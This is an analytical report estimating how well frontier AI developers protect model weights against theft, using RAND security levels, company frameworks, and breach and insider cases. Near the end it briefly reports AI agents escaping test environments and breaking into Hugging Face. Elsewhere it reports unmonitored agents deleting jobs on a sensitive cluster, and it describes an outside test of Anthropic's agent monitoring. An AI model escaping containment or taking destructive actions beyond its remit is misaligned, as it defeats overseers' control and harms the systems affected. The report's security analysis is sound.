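The authors agree most firmly on the upper limit. None put any company at SL5, and the most generous thought only that some might be starting on SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice as short of SL5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), thought that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from doing so. These sources share many biases, but all of them would have to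 be wrong by a level or more for a leading company to be at SL5, whereas an error of half a level would be enough to confuse SL2 with SL3.

### How far apart the companies are

Most of these estimates describe a typical company and give little idea of the gap. Ladish thought companies varied but did not say by how much, and Bearman gave the whole group a single security level. Dean, Thiergart and AI Lab Watch were more specific, but they disagree.

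The three companies Dean assessed are at most one level apart. Thiergart's estimates suggest a larger gap. If the labs she placed much lower were at about SL1 and the most advanced had completed SL3, the gap would be two levels. The gap would be three levels if any had completed SL4, but she thought only that some might be starting on it.

Dean's and Thiergart's estimates differ partly because they rated different groups of companies. Dean picked three of the richest and best-known American developers, while Thiergart spoke of frontier labs in general, which probably include companies with much smaller security teams. Their estimates for the typical company were close. Dean expected leading American companies to stay at SL2 until 2026, and Thiergart, in May 2025, placed most labs between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. They could both be right if the three companies at the top had similar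 security and a few others were well behind. Thiergart did not identify the companies at the bottom, so this can't be checked.

AI Lab Watch's estimates for three of its four companies fit the view that the gap is narrower. It puts OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about SL2 and Anthropic perhaps close to SL3. It doubts xAI's claim to SL3 but doesn't estimate the company's actual level, which could be anywhere below SL3.

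The experts also disagree about who is ahead. Dean thought Google might be a level above Anthropic and OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner suggested that DeepMind perhaps had the best security because it could use Google's infrastructure. AI Lab Watch's account would put Anthropic at or above DeepMind. They disagree because Dean and Aschenbrenner reasoned from Google's general strength as a technology company, while AI Lab Watch looked at the security DeepMind claimed for its models. A careful company might claim less than it has achieved, so DeepMind's claim of SL2 doesn't rule out SL3.

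But there is good reason not to rely too heavily on Google's general reputation. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called the infrastructure for machine learning "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software. He explained that companies often use the same tools, which bring in huge numbers of other people's programs. Some of these programs have documentation that warns against relying on them in a secure environment. The low-level software on the chips is usually not audited. A company can protect its email very well and still train its models on such tools. If all the leading developers depend on them, the strongest company's security lead will be smaller than its general reputation suggests. Large technology companies also do not reliably reach SL3, since Lapsus$ broke into both Microsoft and Nvidia.

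### The developers without a rating

Experts have published individual verdicts on only four of the ten developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the one on xAI expresses little more than disbelief. DeepSeek has received a sentence or two, and Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have received no individual verdict.

We can learn little about the Chinese companies even from the estimates for "most labs". Aschenbrenner wrote about American labs, and Bearman discussed Anthropic and OpenAI. Thiergart limited her talk to closed weights and called open weights a "whole other situation", which excludes the main models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The labs she placed at a much lower point are therefore more likely to be Western than Chinese.

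Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on safety as a whole, including how they assess risk, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the security gap. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but these shifts may not reflect any change in how well either company protects its weights. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe, received failing grades, which gives a reason to doubt that weak practice is mainly a Chinese problem.

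Dean is the only one of the six who wrote about Chinese security at any length, and he gave a number only to a fictional leading Chinese company. He expected little investment in security before 2026 because DeepSeek, which published its models and followed close behind the Americans, had less to lose from theft. He forecast that China would begin merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026 and aim for SL3 with state support, mainly because it feared American sabotage. He expected the Chinese project to reach SL5 by late 2027, a few months before the American one, partly because its computers would be in one place and its staff more strictly controlled.

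Even Dean thought the gap depended on whether the state stepped in, so Chinese developers might not stay behind. His prediction of little investment only ran to the start of 2026, and Bearman's estimate, the only later one, doesn't cover China.

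## What developers' own claims show

Several published estimates rely on companies' own statements, and outsiders have little other evidence about Meta and Mistral. Most of these statements appear in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a developer's safeguards, including security, to what its models can do. A statement in a framework may promise a future measure, describe an existing control, or report a result that an outsider has checked, and each type supports a different conclusion about the company's security level.

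### What each kind of claim can support

A developer's promise to improve its security doesn't show what level it has reached today. If a company writes that it will reach SL4 before it trains some future model, that shows what the company thinks the model would need, but nothing about how well its servers are protected now. A promise can still show what a company lacks, because a company that plans to finish a protection next July doesn't fully have it now.

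A company's published list of security controls can show that it falls short of one of RAND's security levels, if a control it describes is weaker than the one RAND asks for. The list can rarely prove that the company has reached a level, because RAND's benchmarks are cumulative and no company publishes every measure they contain.

An auditor who confirms that two people must approve each request for the weights has checked a control, but RAND's definitions are about outcomes. Hiring a team to spend $1 million trying to steal the weights tests an outcome, though one failed attempt is weak evidence of security. Even if such teams would succeed half the time, one team would still fail half the time. Five independent failures in a row would be good evidence that the success rate is lower, since they would have only about a 3 percent chance of happening otherwise. No Western developer in this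 comparison appears to have published a result like that.

A company's claim is also weaker evidence when the company benefits from making it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a company at SL3 would claim it can stop criminals, and a 60 percent chance that a company at SL2 would claim the same, out of optimism or for marketing. The claim is then 1.5 times as probable from the SL3 company (the likelihood ratio), so someone who thought the two levels equally likely should raise their estimate for SL3 only to 60 percent. Now suppose the company admits that it can't stop its own researchers from stealing the weights. There is perhaps a 5 percent chance that a company that could stop them would say this, while the chance might be 50 percent for one that couldn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so someone who started at even odds should now be 91 percent confident that the company can't stop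 them. These figures are invented, but companies' admissions of what they can't do are usually the most informative sentences in these documents.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic publishes more about its security than most developers, so its documents are the best place to practise the sorting. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs). This is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

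Anthropic dropped that structure in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, presents the company's own plan alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, and mentions RAND's scale only in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once its models can substitute for the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. For the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. For automated research, it plans experimental security projects and much more complete records of what happens inside the company.

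Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the SL4 recommendation by itself because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate research, or if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model is containing the risk better than Anthropic is. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it expects that it will often know too little. The SL4 recommendation therefore doesn't describe Anthropic's security or set a date for improving it.

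In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) lists public goals with dates and reports whether it met them. The policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments". The main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements across the company's systems by 1 July 2027. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that the industry should be near SL4 at that point. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the security goal falls up to six months later.

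The roadmap also shows how far Anthropic was from SL4 in autumn 2026. RAND's SL4 requires weights to be kept only in installations physically separate from everything else. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of old versions of the roadmap, records a plan for a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that its staff could work on more ordinary improvements, and wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and run work in them to measure the lost productivity, but had done little about physical security. It had also begun putting some of the necessary controls into real use and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic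 was thus preparing for parts of SL4, and its statement that it had not yet reached that level deserves a good deal of trust.

Another old goal bears on SL3. Anthropic's non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024, given in notes on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), included research tools without direct access to weights. In February 2026, Anthropic listed projects it might choose. One was a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through a controlled interface "rather than interaction with raw model weights". The proposal for a pilot implies that some staff were still working with raw weights and that Anthropic had not finished carrying out its 2024 plan. It picked two other projects instead.

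This supports Dean's assumption that many researchers at leading companies had fuller access than vetted software would give them. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic is at SL3, because RAND allows up to 100 people to run any code on the weights if the server lets out very little data, and "interaction with raw model weights" could describe that arrangement. Dean also thought the companies probably already relied on an encryption technique called confidential computing. But Anthropic listed a study of whether it could use the technique at every stage of a model's life, so its use was evidently partial at most.

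### Which attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a programme meant to protect the weights of models that Anthropic protects at ASL-3 "against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, and corporate espionage actors". The company excludes from this scope state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and sophisticated insiders. It writes that defending against states and sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

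Two of these exclusions have no bearing on SL3, because RAND doesn't expect an SL3 company to stop a state, and a group with a state's resources would have far more than the SL3 attacker's $1 million. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders does matter, because it covers largely the same people RAND requires an SL3 company to stop. Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access to the systems that process the weights, rather than by training as a spy. AI Lab Watch had criticised the same exclusion in 2025. Anthropic therefore claims to meet most of what RAND's SL3 requires against outsiders, but not what it requires against insiders.

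Anthropic narrowed this claim on 14 May 2025. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. In the changelog, Anthropic said that ASL-3 addresses the danger of many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it considered more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft. It also said that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. This argument about how much protection the risk deserves has a weakness, because a stolen file can be copied without limit. One dishonest employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The change also made the written standard easier to meet without itself improving security, so claims should be dated and their footnotes read.

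Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's review, found that its scope was unchanged and still excluded nation states and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could protect against those threats. This is weak evidence about its rivals, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems, but it agrees with the outside estimates that put even the best-protected developer below SL5. Anthropic also gave reasons to expect that protecting its models will get harder. They run on a growing number of machines from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing its weights also becomes more attractive.

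### Anthropic's ten controls on RAND's scale

The February report also describes ten security controls, and these descriptions are the most checkable statements in any of Anthropic's documents. The table compares six of the controls with the nearest measure in RAND's benchmarks. Theo Bearman counted two of them, allowing only approved software to run (allowlisting) and limiting outgoing data, as steps towards SL4.

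| Anthropic's control | Nearest RAND measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys for logging in | SL2 | none visible |
| Weights can't be written to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter | SL2, weights stay on servers | none visible |
| A second employee approves access to weights | SL3, several people including a senior executive approve each full copy | fewer approvers, no mention of an executive |
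| Only approved software runs on employee devices | SL4, by Bearman's reading | Anthropic mentions employee devices, not the servers that hold the weights |
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | SL3 for one way of working with weights, SL4 for every connection | network-level, with no published rate and no mention of hardware |
| Separate networks for more and less sensitive systems | SL4, physically separate installations | isolation between networks, not separate buildings or cables |

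Allowlisting on laptops is a real obstacle to attackers, because many break-ins begin when an employee runs a malicious program. It does not stop someone who already controls a server where the weights are in use. RAND's SL4 calls for allowlisting across the whole system, so Anthropic's laptop allowlisting covers only part of the measure.

Anthropic doesn't give the rate at which it limits outgoing data, probably for good reason, but the control can't be assigned a security level without it. Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. If the file were 2 terabytes, copying it out would take about 20 years at RAND's suggested SL4 ceiling, which averages about 25 kilobits per second. At 100 megabits per second, which many home internet connections exceed, it would take 44 hours. Delaying a thief for the two months in Dean's definition would require a limit of about 3 megabits per second. Anthropic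 says only that the control makes large thefts slower and easier to detect, which suggests it relies partly on somebody noticing.

The way a company enforces the limit matters as much as the rate. RAND's SL4 uses hardware limits, which an attacker can't change by taking over an administrator's account. If Anthropic's "network-level" restrictions are software settings, an attacker with the right account could raise them. Other controls on the list make that account harder to use. Privileged users have to log in again every hour, and systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, so an attacker would have to work from inside Anthropic's network. Based on the published description, the data limits belong at SL3 at best. Allowlisting is a partial SL4 measure, but Anthropic hasn't shown that it has all of SL3.

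Anthropic's list of ten "notable" controls leaves out some protections the company planned in 2024, such as decoy copies of the weights to catch intruders and a formal programme against insider threats. RAND calls for decoys at SL3. Their absence from the list is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use them, since the list covers only "notable" controls and a company with decoys has good reason to keep them secret.

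We also don't know how widely the ten controls apply. Anthropic's inventory in the same report shows that customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The inventory covers Anthropic's devices and staff in some detail, but Anthropic doesn't say there which controls also apply inside the partners' data centres. This matters because a thief would look for the least protected copy of the model. Anthropic seems to expect a related problem, because in October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to its roadmap as it began to build more of its own.

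According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its August report but blacked out caveats to six of them without identifying which six. In February, it had marked only one redaction in the list, on the approval of access by a second employee. The controls may have become worse, or Anthropic may only have described the same controls more honestly in the version its staff can read. Either way, outsiders should treat at least some of the ten as weaker than their one-line descriptions. The blogger also describes an incident in which AI agents outside Anthropic's automated monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, which the company discovered because the jobs were gone. That monitoring watches AI agents and is separate from the security logs on the list, but the incident shows that a control can exist without covering important machines.

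### What outsiders have checked at Anthropic

The published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't cover the security of its model weights. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research, and Anthropic gave it material that wasn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review still helps in judging how much to discount a company's summary of its own safety, because experts with extra access were not convinced by a confident conclusion.

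According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is closer to a test of outcomes than anything else in Anthropic's documents. Outsiders would learn far more from a similar attack on the protections around its model weights than from another list of controls.

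Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. Reviewers would see nearly everything, including the passages cut for safety, so they could read the caveats to those six controls. Each year a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but the policy explicitly excludes whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two general standards for corporate information security. A certificate for either would confirm that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but companies at very different RAND levels could hold one.

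### What the other companies commit to

The other five Western developers publish less information comparable with RAND's benchmarks, and only some of them name the kind of attacker they aim to stop.

| Developer | Attacker it names | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "most non-state attackers", but not insiders with access to systems that process weights | description, with some controls listed |
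| OpenAI | none in particular in its 2025 framework | promise, with kinds of control listed |
| Google DeepMind | those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 would stop, depending on the model | recommendation |
| Meta | none | promise, limited by feasibility and cost |
| xAI | a "motivated non-state actor" | claim about the outcome |
| Mistral | none in a framework of its own | promise, through the EU's Code of Practice |

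The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls such as access management, layered defences and supplier checks. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for Critical, and promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had. This list of controls is hard to place on RAND's scale because both weak and strong access management would fit it. AI Lab Watch put the written standard at SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI added security rules in August and September 2026, so an estimate based on the 2025 text is out of date.

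Google DeepMind expresses its own security recommendations as SL levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind ties the highest level to automated research and argues that the benefit depends on whether other developers do the same. These are targets for models with certain abilities, so they don't show how secure Google DeepMind is now. It separately claims to have reached SL2, which may understate its security, since a company that recommends SL2 for its current models has little reason to claim more.

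Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still giving away the weights of its main models, so much of the document is about whether to release a model at all. If a model is too dangerous to release, Meta promises to restrict access to a small group and to protect the model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical. Because Meta can decide how much security is too expensive and doesn't specify which attackers it should be able to stop, an SL1 company and an SL4 company could both keep this promise.

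In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy. Mistral was not among them, though it and other developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. Mistral's public commitments on security came mainly through the European Union, and they don't describe the protections it has built.

### xAI and the motivated non-state actor

xAI makes the boldest claim of the six. It has claimed that its security is good enough to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. Read literally, this goes beyond SL3. RAND asks that an SL3 system "likely" stop a criminal gang with $1 million, and xAI claims to prevent the theft without any such qualifier or limit on the thief's budget. An employee who steals the weights for money is also a motivated person who doesn't work for a state, so the claim includes the insiders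 whom Anthropic excludes.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, found xAI's claim very hard to believe. He gave little argument, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Lapsus$ got into Microsoft and Nvidia, which have far larger security teams than xAI, and xAI probably depends on the same insecure machine-learning tools as its rivals. Anthropic has worked on its security for years and describes its controls in much more detail, but it claims to stop only "most" non-state attackers and excludes insiders with access. xAI therefore claims more than Anthropic, with much less evidence that anyone could check.

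xAI doesn't appear to have answered the objection in public. A defender could say that "non-state actor" normally means an outsider, and on that reading the claim is close to Anthropic's. xAI also trains in its own data centres and has a smaller staff than Google or Meta, which may mean fewer copies of the weights and fewer people who can reach them. And RAND itself advises companies to keep the details of their defences secret, so a short description might come from a careful company.

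The last point explains why xAI would withhold a list of controls, but not the lack of an outside opinion, since an auditor could confirm a level without revealing how the company reached it. Having few copies and few staff helps, but a smaller company usually also has fewer security staff, and RAND calls for at least two dozen of them at SL3. Stein-Perlman's doubt about the claim is reasonable, but it is not an estimate of xAI's level. Almost any developer would like to make this claim, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change an estimate for xAI. It would be a mistake to rate xAI at SL3 because it said so or at SL1 because it offered no evidence.

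### The attackers in the EU's Code of Practice

European rules may make these claims easier to compare. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and they can voluntarily use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do.

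This resembles RAND's SL3, which also combines a criminal group with an insider. But the Code doesn't set the attacker's budget or how reliably a developer must stop the attacker, so two companies could both comply while defending against very different attackers. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. As open-weight models improve, a developer whose private model falls behind the best of them would no longer have to protect that model under this part of the Code. That might matter for Mistral sooner than for the companies whose private models lead the field.

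Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The four Chinese developers were not among the signatories that the European Commission listed in August 2025. Signing is a promise, so it adds little to any estimate of a company's current security level. The Code requires a security goal that covers insiders, and Anthropic signed it but excluded insiders with access from ASL-3. Part of the explanation may be that ASL-3 still covers "unsophisticated insiders". Anthropic also addresses its legal obligations in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it says also covers how it protects the weights. ASL-3 may therefore not include everything Anthropic does about its own staff.

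### Grades for frameworks

Two organisations have graded these frameworks, but neither set of grades measures security alone. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well a company's published policies identify, measure and control risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has an indicator called Risk Treatment, which concerns the measures a company commits to once it has found a risk. Even this one indicator combines protecting the weights with other measures, such as preventing misuse by customers.

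These grades measure whether a policy is specific, whether it has thresholds, and whether outsiders could tell if the company broke it. They are useful for judging how accountable a company is, but they are weak evidence of how well it is protected against theft, because a company can have excellent security and a vague policy, or a precise policy that it doesn't follow. A grade can also change when security doesn't. In October 2024, although Anthropic's weights had presumably not become easier to steal, SaferAI lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because it thought a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced specific commitments with vaguer ones.

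The grades also favor companies that publish more. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish long frameworks and frequent reports, came top. That output might reflect a culture that takes security seriously, in which case the grades are weak evidence of better protection, or it might reflect a larger policy team. There is reason to doubt that grades closely track protection, because SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at a time when anyone could download the weights of Meta's main models.

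## What breaches and insider cases show

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of its frontier model weights, though it noted other kinds of breaches, including one of Microsoft's email. During 2026, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, Anthropic made several security mistakes within weeks of each other, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging a conference room. None of the public accounts of these cases, up to early December, mentions stolen weights, so the finding still seems to hold.

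Weights have leaked from copies that developers shared with approved outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A year later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Neither company was guarding these files as its most valuable secret.

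### How far one incident should move an estimate

No theft of weights from a developer has been confirmed, so outsiders have to use incidents that did not get as close to the weights. The likelihood ratio, which the previous section applied to companies' claims, also works for incidents. An outsider writes the current estimate as odds, then multiplies the odds by how many times as probable the incident is at one security level as at the other. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often incidents happen at each level.

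Suppose someone thinks a developer is equally likely to be at SL2 or SL3, then hears of a security lapse there, such as a leaked internal document. If such a lapse happens in a given year at 60 percent of SL2 companies and 40 percent of SL3 companies, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the odds move from 50:50 to 60:40 in favour of SL2. That is a small change, even though the lapse may be in the news for a week.

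Now suppose a lone criminal steals the weights. If that happens in a year to 10 percent of SL2 companies and 1 percent of SL3 companies, the ratio is 10 and the odds move to 91:9. The theft is much more informative than a document leak because well-run companies leak documents too, while an SL3 company should be able to stop a whole gang with $1 million and so should rarely lose its weights to one criminal.

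A theft by a stronger attacker would be less informative about the same question. If a state team would succeed against 30 percent of SL2 companies and 20 percent of SL3 companies in a year, a proven theft by that team moves the odds only to 60:40, the same as the leaked document. The theft would be much better evidence for distinguishing SL3 from SL4. If the team would succeed against only 5 percent of SL4 companies, the theft is four times as probable at SL3 as at SL4.

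The starting odds also matter. Someone who was 80 percent sure that the developer was at SL3 would still be 73 percent sure after the leaked document, but only 29 percent sure after the lone criminal's theft.

The useful facts about an incident are how close the intruder came to the weights and how few resources they needed. The table gives both for the main public cases at Western developers.

| Case | What the person reached | Who it was |
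|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | more than 500 files on AI infrastructure | an employee |
| OpenAI, 2023 | internal messages about the company's technology | an outsider, apparently acting alone |
| xAI, 2025 | the ability to query unreleased models | anyone who found a published key |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | early information about a new model, and the source code of a product | anyone, with no attack needed |
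| Anthropic, April 2026 | use of Claude Mythos Preview | an unauthorised group, through a contractor's access |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | recordings of meetings | an employee |

### Break-ins and lapses

Theo Bearman, in The Attack Surface, mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI in which a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The New York Times, which made the breach public in July 2024, reported that OpenAI's executives had told staff about it in April 2023. According to the report, they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

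If the executives were right, one person with modest resources got through OpenAI's outer defences, which an SL2 company should usually prevent. But nobody outside the company knows whether the hacker tried to reach the weights and failed or never tried. The breach is also more than three years old, and OpenAI has changed a great deal since. The case is weak evidence that OpenAI was below SL3 in 2023 and almost no evidence about its level now.

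In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured its web publishing system, which made information about Mythos Preview public before the company intended. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme giving selected organisations early use of the model.

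Bearman thought the reported April breach was perhaps the most significant, and it came closest to exposing the weights. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access. Rebuilding the model from its answers would have taken an enormous number of queries. The breach shows that Anthropic had given a partner access to its most restricted model without making sure that only the partner could use it. If Anthropic manages partners' access to the weights the same way, the partners' copies are a weak point, but that isn't clear from the public accounts.

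Counting the three lapses in two months as one or two pieces of weak evidence for SL2 seems about right, because they probably weren't independent. All three happened within weeks at one company, two involved the same new model, and a hurried launch could explain more than one. If they were independent, multiplying the ratio of 1.5 three times would give about 3.4 and move even odds to 77:23 in favour of SL2. A ratio of 1.5 may also be too high for the two March exposures, which came from publishing tools, because a company that guards its weights very well may still have a careless web team. The chance of such a lapse might be 55 percent at SL2 and 45 percent at SL3, a ratio of only 1.2. As weak evidence, the lapses are compatible with Bearman's own estimate of SL3 for the industry, despite his harsh words about Anthropic.

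xAI's lapses involved keys, the secret strings of characters that let a program use a company's models. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published one in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anyone who found the key could have queried unreleased models, including some that xAI had adapted for Elon Musk's other companies. A security firm had warned the employee at the start of March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In July, Krebs reported that a US government employee had published another key, which gave access to more than 50 xAI models.

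Employees everywhere publish keys by accident, so a leak alone is weak evidence of poor security. It is more informative that xAI's key kept working for two months. Automatic scanners can find leaked keys on public sites, and an outside firm had found this one, so a company looking for its own keys should have disabled it quickly. The firm first warned only the employee, though, and the code disappeared within hours once the firm contacted the security team. If a company at SL1 has a 30 percent chance of leaving a published key working for two months and a company at SL2 has a 10 percent chance, the ratio is 3, twice that of the generic lapse above. The keys gave access to the models' answers but not their weights, so we can't use the case to place xAI on the scale, but it does make xAI's claim about the "motivated non-state actor" harder to believe.

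Some AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. These escapes are evidence that the developers did not fully control outgoing traffic from those environments, but the same may not be true of the servers that hold the model weights.

### Employees who took secrets

The best-documented insider case is at Google, which Dean and Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Linwei Ding joined in 2019 and worked on software for the company's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. Mint reported that a court convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages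 of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

According to the charges, as described in Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This got them past the software that Google used to stop confidential data from leaving. He also had a colleague scan his badge so that he would seem to be at the office. He needed only the access that his job gave him, not a budget or hacking skill.

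This method would not work for weights. Even at 2 megabytes each, 500 files come to about a gigabyte, and a 2-terabyte weights file is 2,000 times as large. Nobody can paste it into a notes application either. Ding's success is therefore weak evidence of whether Google limited large transfers from the servers that held Gemini, or of who could read its weights. But his uploads ended in May 2023, and Google, one of the richest technology companies, did not learn of them until that December. This delay somewhat weakens Dean's suggestion that Google might be at SL3 because it is an established company, at least for 2023.

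On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company used its own AI models to trace the device to an engineer, dismissed him and called in the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still in court.

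The speed of the discovery counts in OpenAI's favour. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* dates the recorder's installation to about 28 September, two days before the company found it. But The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a prosecutor later told the court investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors also described AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). If the prosecutors' account is right, OpenAI missed many earlier recordings before it found the recorder.

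For about a month, the engineer had asked an AI assistant at work about meeting rooms and their calendars, according to the FBI's complaint. The conference room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it almost a dozen times in September, although he had no reason to be there. OpenAI seems to have connected these warning signs only after it found the device. An insider-threat programme is supposed to connect them earlier, and such a programme is much of the difference between SL2 and SL3. However, the device recorded conversations, and a company might monitor access to its weights far more closely than it monitors a conference room.

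Whether the engineer was working for anyone also matters, because an employee acting alone is an SL3 threat, while one directed and equipped by a state is a threat at SL4 or above. In October the prosecutors left both possibilities open, citing his frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (*US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, The Straits Times). By mid-November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A few days later, the prosecutor who described the recordings said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, though an engineer could have some there for his job. When releasing him on a $1 million bond, the judge said there was "no spy story" before the court.

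KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since asked the court to jail him again, citing his communications with Saudi officials as a reason he might flee. The judge who first detained him had also mentioned an offer by the Saudi government to pay his bail. Governments sometimes help citizens in trouble abroad whom they did not send, so the offer is weak evidence that Saudi Arabia directed him. Based on public information, the most reasonable working assumption is that he was an employee acting for himself, which would make the case a test of OpenAI at SL3. The trial, due to start on 20 January 2027, may change that assumption.

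### The claim that spies are already inside

Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, went much further. In a podcast interview, he said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for the claim beyond his word.

The claim is somewhat plausible. In 2022 a US court found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi officials, and prosecutors accused a colleague of the same. A 90 percent chance of at least one spy also requires only a small chance that any given employee is one. If the two companies together employ 10,000 people, and each person has the same independent chance of being a spy, a chance of about 1 in 4,300 per person makes it 90 percent likely that at least one is.

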